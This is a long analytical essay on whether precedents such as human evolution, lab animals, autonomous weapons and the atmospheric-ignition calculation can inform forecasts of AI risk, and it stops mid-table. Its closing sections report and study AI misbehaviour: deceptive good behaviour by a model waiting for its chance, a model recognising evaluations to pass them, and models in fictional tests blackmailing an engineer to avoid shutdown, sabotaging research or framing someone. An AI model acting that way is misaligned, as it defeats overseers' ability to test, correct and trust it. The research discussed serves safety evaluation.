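A defender of Pope's account can reply that beaver dams and mirror neurons are poor substitutes for speech. A young monkey can copy a movement without learning why it works, and beavers show little sign of improving on their grandparents' designs. The defender could reword the account to say that animals lacked a way for each generation to build on the last.

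This is a good reply, but it leaves open why humans could build on earlier learning when other clever animals could not. The large gap in speed between brains and genes helps explain why the jump was so big, but not what started it. If a small change was enough to set off cultural evolution, something similar might happen with AI, and the human precedent would then favour those who expect a sudden change.

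As the table above shows, if there was only an even chance that causes peculiar to evolution would have produced the jump, learning of it raises the probability of a general cause from 10% to 18%. Pope can therefore have some doubt about those causes and still conclude that evolution is weak evidence. But his title claimed that it is "no evidence", which would require him to be almost certain, and our knowledge of prehistory doesn't seem good enough for that.

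### The same dispute about laboratory animals

Medical researchers have argued about causal differences for much longer, because they routinely treat results in rats and mice as precedents for people. In *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research* (1995), the philosophers LaFollette and Shanks argued that animal experiments are a poor way to test what a substance will do to humans. They held that an inference from an animal to a person is sound only if there are "no causally relevant disanalogies" between the two.

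They gave reasons to doubt that this condition is usually met. Animals may perform the same function by different means. Cats, rats, pigs and humans all clear the chemical phenol from their bodies by two chemical routes. Humans send about 80% of it down one route and 12% down the other. In rats the split is 45% to 40%. Pigs have little capacity for the route that humans use most, and cats have little for the other. Even in rats and mice, which are fairly closely related, cancer tests agreed for only 70% of the substances tested on both. Agreement fell to 51% when researchers compared whether the cancers appeared in the same part of the body.

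A defender of animal tests had pointed out that every chemical definitely known to cause cancer in people also causes it in rats at high doses. LaFollette and Shanks replied that of 20 substances that probably don't cause cancer in humans, 19 caused it in rats. If rats get cancer from nearly everything, we would expect a rat to get it whether or not the substance is dangerous to people, so the result is very weak evidence of danger to people. Pope raised the same problem about evolution.

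LaFollette and Shanks accept that an experiment on rats can suggest a hypothesis for researchers to test in some other way, even if the rat's body works differently. The zoologist Elie Metchnikoff developed his theory of how cells defend the human body after watching digestion in the mobile cells of a starfish larva. Pope is stricter and would not allow evolution even as an illustration. His argument about probability doesn't justify going that far. It shows that the human jump is not evidence of a general cause, but a case that isn't evidence can still suggest something worth checking.

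Taken literally, the condition proves too much. In *Causal Disanalogy I*, LaFollette and Shanks (1996) acknowledge that complete causal sameness is "an incredibly strong condition, even within a species", because people differ in their genes, development and surroundings. These differences can alter how someone responds to a drug. If any causally relevant difference blocked an inference, doctors could not use a trial on one group of patients to predict how the next patient would respond. Yet LaFollette and Shanks recommend clinical and epidemiological studies of people in place of animal tests, and such studies are useful only if doctors can apply the results to people who did not take part.

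They can avoid this problem because elsewhere they say that the more important the causal differences are, the less confident we should be. On that reading, people may safely learn from studies of other people, who differ from them relatively little. But then a causal difference between rats and humans is not enough to show that we can't learn about humans from rats. Someone has to work out whether the difference is large enough to matter for the question at hand.

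### Comparing the steps of a mechanism

The philosopher Daniel Steel took up that task in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). He thought any account of such inferences, including those from one group of people to another, must explain how they can succeed despite causally relevant differences, since the populations scientists compare nearly always have some. Russo's *Comparative process tracing* (2009) mentions Steel's example of a US government auction of broadcasting licences. Economists tested possible rules on small groups in a laboratory, and the 1994 auction went as they expected.

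An account must also avoid what Steel called the extrapolator's circle. We test dangerous substances on rats because we can't test them on people. But to know that rats are a good guide, we seem to need to know how the substance works in people, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need the rats. LaFollette and Shanks had already raised the same problem as an objection to animal testing.

Steel's answer, which he called comparative process tracing, is to compare the mechanism only at the steps where a difference is likely and would matter. If an early difference would have to show up at a later step, researchers can check the later step and skip the earlier ones. They need to know something about the human body, but not the whole chain from cause to effect. Steel has conceded that the method is still a form of argument by analogy, though Russo thinks this doesn't change the basis of Steel's project.

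His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on crops such as maize and peanuts. It caused liver cancer in rats, but early tests found no such effect in mice. People who had eaten more of it had more cancer, but they might also have differed in other ways, and nobody could ethically feed it to volunteers. So researchers had to decide whether humans were more like rats or mice.

In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott describes the steps that researchers compared in mice, rats and humans. The body processes aflatoxin in two phases. Enzymes first convert it into other compounds, and this phase was similar in all three species, though even faster in mice. The body then makes those compounds harmless. Mice did this extremely well, while rats and humans did not.

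| Step | Mice | Rats | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase of processing | Similar, but faster | Similar | Similar |
| Second phase, which makes the products harmless | Very effective | Much less effective | Much less effective |
| Cancer from aflatoxin | Not found in early tests | Found | The question at issue |

The researchers also tracked the poison that escaped the second phase. In living rats, it attached to the DNA of liver cells, which then had unusually many mutations of one type. Aflatoxin produced the same mutations in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concluded that the rat was the better guide. More poison attached to DNA in human cells than in rats, which suggested that rat studies might even underestimate the danger. Trott adds that this compares human cells in a dish with cells in a living rat, so some of the difference could be due to the dish.

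Other studies have found that aflatoxin does cause cancer in infant mice, which may complicate the example. The finding would support Steel's explanation if infant mice detoxify aflatoxin less well than adults do, but if they detoxify it equally well, his explanation is incomplete.

How closely two cases must match depends on how ambitious the conclusion is. In the version Russo describes, we know that a substance promotes cancer in rats through a mechanism whose parts don't work against each other. We may then infer that it promotes cancer in humans if the mechanism operates without interruption in at least some of them. This conclusion can be true even if many people have some protective difference, but it doesn't tell us how many people will fall ill. Predicting that number would require a much closer match between rats and humans.

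A close match at one step can also mislead. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes the trial of TGN1412, a drug that activates immune cells by binding to a particular receptor. Researchers had tested it on monkeys because the part of the receptor outside the cell was identical in monkeys and humans. They then gave six volunteers a dose 500 times smaller than one that had not harmed the monkeys, and the volunteers suffered a catastrophic immune reaction. The researchers had been right about the mechanism they checked, but a likely explanation is that humans had another one, because the human cells that drove the reaction carry the receptor and the corresponding monkey cells do not.

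Even closely related species can respond differently to a disease, so researchers still need to check. Chimpanzees share about 99% of our protein-coding DNA, yet Green writes in *Animal Models of Human Disease* that chimpanzees infected with HIV in the laboratory did not develop the AIDS symptoms seen in people. Scientists later observed similar symptoms in wild chimpanzees that carried a related virus, so the difference was less complete than it had seemed.

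When researchers can't compare mechanisms directly, they sometimes look for the same result in many different species. If an effect appears in all of them, it probably doesn't depend on the peculiarities of any one. Exceptions are also informative. The first statin barely lowered cholesterol in rats, and the company that had discovered it almost gave up on it. The chemist Akira Endo and his colleagues found that the rat's liver was making more of the enzyme that the drug blocked, which cancelled the effect. They expected the drug to work in animals that don't compensate like this, and it did in dogs and monkeys.

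### Tracing the steps from evolution to AI

Pope's argument is a comparison of this kind. He leaves aside most of the differences between an animal and a neural network and concentrates on one step, what happens to the learning when the learner is gone. He also has an advantage over a toxicologist, because engineers designed the training process and can say how many updates it makes and where it stores the results. The extrapolator's circle is therefore not much of a problem for existing systems, but it is a bigger problem for future ones, since nobody knows how engineers will train them.

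| Step | Human evolution, on Pope's account | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Where most of the learning happens | In brains, about a billion steps for each step of selection | In one main process, gradient descent |
| What becomes of it | Nearly all lost at death until culture preserved some | Stays in the model's parameters |
| What could suddenly be released | Almost everything that brains had been learning | Nothing known of similar size |

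Since 2023, developers have begun training models to reason at length about hard problems, which bears on the first two rows. A model may now produce a very long chain of working before it receives a score. A commenter on the essay asked whether this brings back the parallel with evolution, since many fast steps again take place within one slow one. Another commenter replied that developers can train the model on the content of its working as well as on the final result, whereas what an animal sees in its lifetime never enters the genes of its offspring. The model also begins each new problem with everything it learned in earlier training. These seem to be real causal differences, but the first depends on a choice that developers could make differently.

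Critics have also suggested that AI does waste learning on a large scale. If someone explained a new idea to GPT-4 and then opened a new conversation, the explanation was lost, much as what an octopus learns is lost to its young. Many chatbots now keep notes between conversations, so developers have started to recover some of this learning. If they continue gradually, a sudden release becomes less likely. But nobody has shown how much learning there is to recover, and the third row depends on that amount.

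Even if every row of the table is right, AI could still advance very quickly for some other reason, much as TGN1412 harmed people through a mechanism that the monkeys lacked. Pope acknowledges that AI systems might speed up AI research, as they have since begun to do, or seek out new training data that gave them useful skills. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would release learning built up over ages.

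He also thinks people could study both processes in advance by experimenting on existing systems. For example, to find out whether safety methods will keep working after a jump in ability, he proposes picking a method for keeping models well-behaved and a technique for making them more capable, more or less at random, and measuring whether the technique weakens the safety method. He expected most pairs to work together with some ordinary engineering. He foresaw exceptions for methods that depend on the details of a model's internal structure, which might have to change whenever the structure did.

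## The view that an objection which discards every precedent should be withdrawn

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) attacked Pope's rule about causes rather than accepting it and arguing with him over prehistory. Pope's essay had won first prize in a contest held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* argued that a standard strict enough to dismiss evolution would dismiss nearly everything else people cite. People who take this view think the objector should withdraw the objection, not just word it more carefully, and treat the precedent as some evidence.

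### Mowshowitz's two charges

Pope had ruled out citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress, because AI development lacks what caused the jump in human capabilities. Mowshowitz replied that if people applied the same standard to other past cases, they would have to throw out most or all of them. He did not see Pope or other sceptics proposing to do that, and he did not think it would make sense.

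Mowshowitz also accused Pope of inconsistency. In his experience, Pope often cited parallels between humans and AI as a reason to expect good outcomes, even though similar differences are easy to find between the two. Mowshowitz agreed that humans are important evidence about AI, and wanted evolution to be treated the same way.

Mowshowitz then imagined a past in which civilisation took millions of years to develop, with steady gains in ability throughout, and people consciously tried to leave as many descendants as they could. He argued that we would surely have found that reassuring about AI, so what actually happened must count as evidence in the other direction.

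He even drew a lesson from EVO-Inc., the imaginary car maker that used landmines as hubcaps. He wrote that if such a company had come to dominate the market, we would have learned something about whether to trust companies to notice obvious dangers.

### Pope's answers

Pope replied at length in the comments. To show that his standard was not unusual, he pointed out that he cannot learn anything about North Korea's nuclear weapons programme from the pattern of dust on his pillow.

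Mowshowitz accepted this about arbitrary pairs of facts, but people don't choose precedents arbitrarily. They cite evolution because they have noticed a resemblance. Similar cases always differ somewhere in their causes, and Mowshowitz thought such a difference should usually weaken the comparison rather than rule it out.

Pope's better answer is to compare what a shared cause does in evolution and in AI. He says we should work out what caused the outcome in evolution, use that outcome to revise our beliefs about the causes, and then see what the revised beliefs imply for AI. This gives him only lessons he considers trivial or obvious, such as that human-level intelligence is possible and that a network trained from scratch on different data will behave differently.

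He illustrates this with the hypothesis that learners do what they are trained to do, without surprises. He thinks the hypothesis is false, but closer to the truth than many people in the debate believe. If it were true, it would be fairly good news about AI. But it also predicts that modern people will behave very differently from their ancestors, because each brain learns afresh and now learns from different surroundings. The change in human behaviour is therefore no reason to reject the hypothesis.

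Pope thinks the brain is a better precedent because the causes it shares with AI play similar roles in both. He gives two examples:

- Brains learn to predict what they will sense next, but they do it by local changes, without gradient descent. So there must be other learning rules that work about as well, at least for networks built like brains.
- People need far less data than GPT-4 did. So there must be network designs that learn much more from the same amount of data.

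As for EVO-Inc., Pope replied that Mowshowitz was assuming a cause common to all car makers, such as the way companies make decisions. Evolution is not a company and does not make decisions, so its history is no guide to how AI companies might go wrong.

These answers deal with most of the charge that Pope's standard discards everything. The standard excludes a precedent only when we know what caused the outcome and that cause is either absent from AI or plays a different role in it. Electricity could easily meet the standard. If factories gained little from electric motors until their owners reorganised the work, and businesses must also reorganise to use AI well, the same cause could delay the benefits of both. Mowshowitz later accepted that he had read Pope's conclusion more broadly than Pope intended.

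He would still have a strong case against anyone who thought a long list of differences was enough. In another discussion, Pope called evolution analogies bad and mentioned "many specific differences" between evolution and machine learning. The number of differences doesn't matter, but Pope added that they predictably lead to different outcomes, which can be checked. People who accept that claim can also look for a better comparison. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes presents the case from human evolution, then argues that the analogy isn't great and offers a closer one.

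### Whether a smooth history would have been reassuring

The argument from an imagined past has a sound basis in probability. As before, G stands for a general cause of sudden jumps and H for the human jump. Before looking at history, a person's probability for G should equal the average of what they would believe after each possible finding, weighted by how likely each finding is:

P(G) = P(H) × P(G given H) + P(not H) × P(G given not H)

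If a smooth history would have lowered the probability of G, the jump must raise it, because otherwise the two sides could not be equal. But the rise and the fall can be very different in size. Suppose someone initially gives G a 10% probability, and thinks a human jump was certain if G is true and 90% likely if it is false.

| What history might have shown | Chance of finding it | Probability of a general cause afterwards |
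|---|---|---|
| A jump | 91% | 11% |
| A smooth history | 9% | 0% |

This person would have found a smooth history very reassuring, but the jump barely worries them because they expected it. Mowshowitz is right about the direction of the evidence, but that doesn't show how strong it is.

Pope replied that the imagined world is close to impossible and would contradict nearly all his models of how such processes gain abilities. If it were completely impossible, the chance in the first row would be 100% and we would learn nothing from the jump. Mowshowitz disagreed. He said he could write a novel about a culture that honoured people for having many descendants, and that this custom might help explain why its civilisation developed so slowly. Another commenter objected that being able to write a story about a world does not make it plausible.

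The commenter has a point, but an implausible world is still possible. In a later restatement, Pope wrote that human evolution provides "little evidence" of sudden increases in AI's abilities, and his argument supports that claim much better than it supports "no evidence".

### The parallel with the brain

The charge of inconsistency is harder to dismiss. In a podcast interview a few months before Mowshowitz's post appeared, Pope spoke of a "startling degree of convergence" between brains and the best AI systems (Filan, 2023). Both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, such as a sound or a word, and to a lesser extent from reward. Yet in the same interview he said that deep learning, the method behind current AI, is "very, very difficult to reason about via analogy". He compared it to quantum mechanics, which no everyday comparison describes properly.

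The two remarks are compatible, because Pope counts the brain's own learning as a kind of deep learning. But Filan saw a possible inconsistency. Pope distrusted the claim that an intelligent system could have almost any goal, partly because he thought people had arrived at it by introspection. Filan asked why introspection isn't a good way to learn about AI if brains are so much like AI systems. Pope answered that GPT-4 was very bad at introspection, and that the question was about how training shapes a network, while introspection shows only what training has produced. He was not being inconsistent, because he had a specific reason to distrust the parallel in this case.

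His examples about learning rules and data are also fairly safe, because whatever a brain does must be possible. A bird shows that something heavier than air can fly, even though it is very different from an airliner. But the example about data isn't very reassuring, because if some designs need far less data, somebody might find one, and AI could then improve abruptly.

Pope also uses the brain to support a more ambitious conclusion. He thinks the best way to give an AI good values is to reproduce, as far as possible, the process by which people acquire theirs. He compares this to copying a painting. A photograph matches the colours better, but a painter's copy may reproduce the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint, even if nobody thought to ask for them. Similarly, an AI that learned as people do might pick up parts of human values that nobody knew how to specify.

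For the parallel to hold, AI must share whatever makes people care about each other, and critics have suggested causes that it might lack. Most people live among others of roughly equal power. Even someone who is strong today may fall ill tomorrow, and so has a reason to support rules that protect the weak. A very powerful AI might have no such reason. Defenders of the parallel reply that parents love helpless children, that some people care deeply about animals, and that researchers should find out how this happens. That is a good research proposal, but we don't yet know whether the same process would work in an AI.

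Brains also inherit some mechanisms that an AI would not have unless someone built them. Pope described an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected the rats with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer, although salt water had never been a reward. Pope thinks the genome can steer what a brain has already learned. He compares this to training a language model on text labelled as good or bad behaviour, so that people can later use the "good" label to get good behaviour. The comparison is plausible, but engineers would have to choose the right labels.

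The charge of inconsistency therefore holds only where Pope uses the brain as a reason to be hopeful about an AI's values. He should compare causes there as he did for evolution, but his comparison for the brain is far less complete.

### The test applied to people who worry about AI

*But AI is Different* (AgentMa, 2026) uses an argument similar to Mowshowitz's, but to defend reassuring precedents rather than a worrying one. The pseudonymous AgentMa posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on 31 May 2026, noting that the AI model Claude had helped but that the thoughts were AgentMa's own. The post links to a newsletter version, which the newsletter's owner introduces as the work of a friend.

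AgentMa thinks arguments about catastrophic risk from AI depend on the premise that AI is different in kind from anything before it. The essay gives three cases where people use this premise to respond to reassuring evidence.

| Subject | Reassuring evidence | Reply that AI is different |
|---|---|---|
| Control | People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years | Slaves had broadly human goals and limited power |
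| Single-minded pursuit of a goal | Humans and chimpanzees don't pursue one goal strictly | A sufficiently intelligent system will find things to maximise, and workarounds we can't foresee |
| AI that improves itself | Current systems don't do it, and progress depends on building more computing capacity | A system a step above us will get around limits that we think are firm |

According to AgentMa, such replies can defeat any base rate, meaning the frequency with which something has happened in comparable cases. All it takes is to imagine a future system so powerful that the comparison breaks down. The essay calls the premise "self-sealing" because three moves protect it from evidence:

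- The argument is about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and no past case includes one. AgentMa calls this "reference-class escape".
- Whatever obstacle a sceptic mentions, enough intelligence will overcome it. This is "capability-as-universal-solvent".
- Nobody has described the future system in detail, so it can differ from a precedent in whatever way the argument needs. This is "disanalogy on demand".

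As a result, the sceptic's evidence never counts, and the behaviour of present systems never refutes the worrying scenario. AgentMa thinks this explains how well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%.

The criticism that an objection proves too much is fair when the objection is only that superintelligence is unlike anything in history. That objection rules out human evolution as a precedent too, so anyone who makes it should either withdraw it or stop citing evolution as a warning.

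Not all the replies in the table are like this. The one about control gives a causal difference. If owners kept control because slaves had limited power, we should not expect the same result with a system that has much more power than we do. This reason does not apply to many other precedents. The reply about self-improvement is much closer to a fully general counterargument, because one could say the same about any limit. To improve it, someone would have to name a particular limit and explain how a system might get around it.

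Current AI systems can also provide evidence for or against these claims. AI now writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research, so AgentMa's reassuring evidence about self-improvement is already weaker than it looked in May. If AI had turned out to be useless for research, people who predicted otherwise would have had to explain why.

AgentMa's section on proving too much is about the poor record of theoretical predictions. It quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the factions of the Russian Revolution, which argued fiercely about questions such as whether Russia was unique. None anticipated what Patel considers far more important for economic development, such as voluntary exchange and entrepreneurial innovation. AgentMa adds that people still disagree about how much the internet contributed to GDP, or what ended slavery, even with full archives. If we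 can't explain the past with so much information, we should expect to do worse at predicting an unprecedented system by argument alone.

This does prove too much, because it also undermines AgentMa's own precedents. If historians can't agree on why slavery ended, it is hard to be confident about why it lasted so long, or whether the same causes would keep an AI under control. "Luci", a commenter presented as an autonomous AI agent, makes a similar objection under the newsletter version of *But AI is Different*, arguing that placing AI in a class of past cases is as uncertain as removing it from one, so both sides should be much less confident.

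Another commenter, Vivek S, replied on the forum the same day that some questions about AI are hard to answer from history. Vivek S considers past technologies a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy. But Vivek S finds it dubious to conclude that AI will never automate all human-level cognitive work because electricity, television and phones did not, since there is a much clearer way for AI to do it. This is another causal difference, and it rules out those technologies as precedents for full automation but not for how AI will spread.

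Vivek S sees no good alternative to conceptual argument for judging how likely humanity is to lose power to AI. This only partly answers AgentMa, because the best available method may still have a poor record. Vivek S accepts this, saying that no approach is especially good and that people can easily be confused in either direction.

The comment signed by Luci goes further and argues that such wide uncertainty favours caution, because the possible harms are so much larger than the benefits of being right. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the uncertainty alone, because it also depends on the drawbacks of a particular precaution and how much it would reduce the danger.

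## The view that no precedent should carry weight

Some people whose objection rules out every past case are willing to give up their own precedent too. They think most comparisons between AI and other things are bad, including the reassuring ones, and that we should rely on theory and direct evidence instead. The test treats losing every precedent as an absurd result, but they accept it.

### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

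On a podcast, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra repeated a comparison she had heard elsewhere, that making an AI might be like raising a baby chimpanzee or a lion cub. The animal may be charming and raised with great care, but it could still tear its owner's face off once grown.

One critic asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. People also raise retrievers from birth, and the dogs usually grow up friendly. The chimpanzee example shows that a careful upbringing can fail, but it doesn't show that AI is more like a chimpanzee than a dog. The critic suspected that people choose whichever animal suits their conclusion.

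There may be a better reason for the choice. People have long bred dogs for gentleness, but not chimpanzees, so a chimpanzee's owner can only add good manners to whatever is already there. The chimpanzee is the closer match if training does no more than that to an AI, and the retriever is closer if developers can shape an AI's dispositions more deeply. But the two sides disagree about how deeply training works, so neither comparison can settle the dispute.

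Cotra rejects a popular, reassuring comparison of AI to Google Maps. Somebody decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to make it do that, but developers don't produce AI systems this way. Her objection passes the proves-too-much test because it doesn't also rule out comparing AI to a chimpanzee, whose behaviour nobody wrote. The same is true of a retriever, so the objection gives her no reason to prefer the chimpanzee comparison.

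The critic accepts analogies that only explain an idea. But the critic thinks a case should count as evidence only as one member of a class, and that whoever cites it should first look for all the other members. Suppose people have raised 20 kinds of animal and six proved dangerous, a rate of 30% (these numbers are invented). Someone who mentions only chimpanzees, lions and bears makes the rate look like 100%, and someone who mentions only dogs, cats and guinea pigs makes it look like zero, even though every example is true.

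Even with a complete list, people would have to agree that "animals people have raised" is the right class, and they would have to agree on how to count. If we count individual animals instead of kinds, dogs vastly outnumber pet chimpanzees and danger looks rare. Few comparisons in the AI debate come with anything close to a full list, so this standard excludes nearly all of them. A milder proposal is to offer each comparison alongside a rival one and explain where AI falls between the two. That takes little effort and would have improved the argument about chimpanzees.

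### When every legal comparison fails

Lawyers have had similar trouble with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, the legal scholar Crootof (2018) considered four analogies for these weapons and found problems with each.

| Comparison | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weapon | People deploy it and may be able to take control of it | It can act independently |
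| Soldier | It selects targets | It can't judge who is a lawful target |
| Child soldier | It may act unpredictably, and is not criminally responsible | The law bans child soldiers to protect the children |
| Animal used in war | It acts independently, and is not criminally responsible | There is almost no law about such animals |

Whether an army may use an autonomous weapon can depend on whether we compare it to other weapons or to a soldier. The laws of war require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians. A weapon meets this requirement if people can use it in a way that respects the distinction, but a soldier must be able to tell the two apart. In 2018 autonomous weapons could meet the standard for weapons but not the one for soldiers.

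Crootof noticed that both sides of the debate switched between comparisons. Campaigners for a ban compared the weapons to soldiers when they argued that robots have no mercy and that nobody could hold them to account, but to other weapons when they argued that governments could ban them. Opponents of a ban argued that armies could use the weapons lawfully, like other weapons, and also that the weapons would behave better than soldiers because they don't get tired or want revenge. Crootof admits that she did the same in her earlier work.

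An article in the law and security outlet Just Security suggests that animals may be the best of the four comparisons. In the Second World War, armies trained dogs to carry explosives under enemy tanks. The dogs acted independently and training could change their behavior, but nobody could teach them the law of war. However, very few legal rules cover such dogs.

Crootof concludes that governments need new law to supplement existing law. She does not reject all precedents, because many autonomous weapons are similar enough to older weapons for the same rules to work. She also thinks the right comparison can depend on the question. A self-driving lorry might be a "vehicle" under a speed limit and a "driver" when a court decides who is liable for a crash.

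Crootof also does not infer that a policy is wrong just because someone has defended it with a bad precedent. Human Rights Watch had offered the successful ban on blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), she rejected the model but agreed that new regulation was needed.

Forecasters who give up precedents need another way to predict what an AI will do. This puts them in a harder position than lawmakers, who can write a new rule when they run out of comparisons.

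### Calculating whether the air would burn

Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs worried that one might set fire to the atmosphere. If the explosion fused nitrogen nuclei in the air, the energy released might fuse the nuclei around them, and so on around the world. The physicist Arthur Compton thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk this, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

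People had set off explosives for centuries without igniting the air, but none of those explosives came anywhere near the temperatures needed to fuse nitrogen. The objection is that an explosion too cool to fuse nitrogen can't show whether a hotter one would ignite the air. This excludes gunpowder, dynamite and every other explosive then in existence as precedents. It is still a good objection, because whether the air ignites depends on temperature, and the physicists were not relying on a precedent themselves.

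The physicists calculated the answer instead. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it:

energy gained from fusion at temperature T > energy lost as radiation at temperature T

The gain comes from nitrogen nuclei reacting with each other. The main loss comes from electrons, which absorb some of the heat and radiate it, and most of the radiation escapes because air is transparent. Three of the project's scientists wrote up the comparison in 1946. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as taking the chance of a reaction to be as large as the size of the nuclei allowed. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. Inside Science quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

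But the margin of safety they found shrank at extremely high temperatures, and they asked for further work because their argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis. They were writing a year after the first nuclear test, and it is unclear whether the physicists had used exactly the same reasoning before it. In October 1945 Edward Teller told Enrico Fermi that he thought the risk had been greater at that first test than it would be with a much larger hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions at the time of the test had depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

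Later work supported them. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that a bomb could ignite the oceans only if the water contained twenty times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb yielded 20 million megatons.

The calculation succeeded without any earlier explosion as a guide, but it used earlier observations. Physicists already had well-tested laws for how electrons radiate and how nuclei repel each other, and could apply them at new temperatures. AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting from a training method what a much more capable system will want or do. Someone who rejects every precedent for AI therefore has to rely mainly on direct evidence.

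### When direct evidence outweighs a comparison

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a blog post from January 2026, argues for direct evidence with an example about war. Most wars have had fewer than a million casualties, so it is reasonable to expect the same of the next one. But it would be absurd to conclude on that basis that the war between Russia and Ukraine has had fewer than a million, because there are estimates for that war, and even poor ones are far more informative than an average over all wars.

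On this view, a comparison with evolution may have been a sensible part of an estimate in 2005, when there were no systems to study, but researchers can now train a model and see how it behaves in situations it was not trained for. The writer cites a comparison with animals that such evidence overturned. Intelligence and goals go together in animals, so in 2015 it seemed likely that any AI able to hold an intelligent conversation would have obvious goals. Chatbots then turned out to converse well with little sign of goals.

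Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting odds of a claim by the strength of the new evidence, which is how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two people are asking whether a training method will make a model behave well in unfamiliar situations. Precedents have led one to start at 80% and the other at 20%, and then an experiment supports the method.

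| Strength of the evidence | Person who began at 80% | Person who began at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (useless) | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 92% | 43% |
| 10 | 98% | 71% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 96% |

With strong evidence, it hardly matters which precedents they started from. With weak evidence, it matters a great deal.

The war example works well because the estimates concern the same war as the question. The same is true of experiments on present models when the question is about present models. But people who worry about AI are mostly thinking of systems that don't exist yet, which are more like the next war. For the next war, according to the post, an average over past wars is an acceptable starting point, to be adjusted for anything that might make that war unusual.

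The writer admits in a footnote that the war example is itself an analogy. This is only a minor problem, because the example illustrates a rule about evidence that doesn't depend on AI being like a war. A friend had asked for a better analogy than evolution, and the writer had none. If someone asks what in everyday life moves like a rocket in space, the right answer is "nothing", and they have to learn about rocket motion directly. The writer then thought of another answer, which was to play a realistic spaceflight game for fifty hours. For AI, the closest equivalent is probably experience with existing systems.

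### Present AI as a precedent for later AI

Predicting later AI systems from experience with present ones treats the present ones as a precedent. Someone who says that no precedent counts because AI is different therefore has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to today's models. If any large difference in ability makes a past case useless, we can learn nothing about much stronger models from experiments on today's models, and we have only theory to rely on.

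A sensible answer is that successive models share causes that an AI and a chimpanzee don't, because developers train the models by similar methods and on similar data. This justifies giving present models more weight than other precedents. But anyone who gives this answer has abandoned the claim that no precedent counts, and has to ask which of the shared causes will persist in later systems.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide AI development into the time before and the time after an AI becomes strong enough to kill everyone and to resist changes to its goals. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the second.

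In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, reply with, in effect, a proves-too-much argument. They imagine that people use genetic engineering to make each generation cleverer, until enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else. By the reasoning in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, humanity would get only one try at making this safe. Yet the enhanced humans would pass through many intermediate stages, at which people could notice and correct problems. The example is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who, according to Barnett and colleagues, suggest that they favour enhancing human intelligence.

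They could narrow the objection. Enhanced humans would presumably still have human feelings, and would take about twenty years to grow up, among other people. If humanity is safe with them for these reasons, the lack of a second try matters much less. The objection would then apply only to powerful newcomers whose motives we don't understand. Barnett and colleagues would dispute that AI belongs in this group, because they find even its bad behaviour distinctly human. That disagreement is part of a separate dispute over what training does to an AI's motives.

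Barnett and colleagues also question whether there will be a sharp line between before and after. They expect AI systems to spend time in a position like Microsoft's, able to resist control in some circumstances but unable to take over the world. They think OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, observing problems and fixing them. The book argues that slow progress would not help, just as dragons raised in captivity would still roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows how they would behave.

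A gradual increase in power doesn't entirely remove the problem, since some system would still be the first that could win. The remaining risk depends on whether the weaker systems before it would reveal what it will do. An AI that behaves well only because it expects to lose looks the same as one that is sincerely well-behaved. If the insincere AI never made a mistake, its good behaviour would be evidence of strength 1, which is the useless kind in the table.

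But a model that was only waiting for its chance might make mistakes. Suppose each such model had a 10% probability of giving itself away. The probability that 20 of them would all look innocent is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so a clean record would be about eight times as likely if the models were sincere. If the probability of a slip were only 0.1%, all 20 would look innocent 98% of the time, and a clean record would be almost no evidence that they were sincere. This calculation treats the slips as independent, which overstates the evidence for sincerity, because if one model hides its motives well, its successors probably do too.

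Models have already made some evaluations less informative by recognising them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become better at noticing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers partly suppressed this awareness by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. They could correct the result because they had access to the model's internals, which behavioural tests alone would not have given them.

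The Anthropic researcher evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models pretty well aligned and would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a typical person. But evhub is still very worried about future systems.

### How far safety training carries over

Researchers can now measure whether training works beyond the cases it covers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In earlier tests that placed models in fictional dilemmas, some models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it then misbehaved in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of training data are in tokens,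 which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
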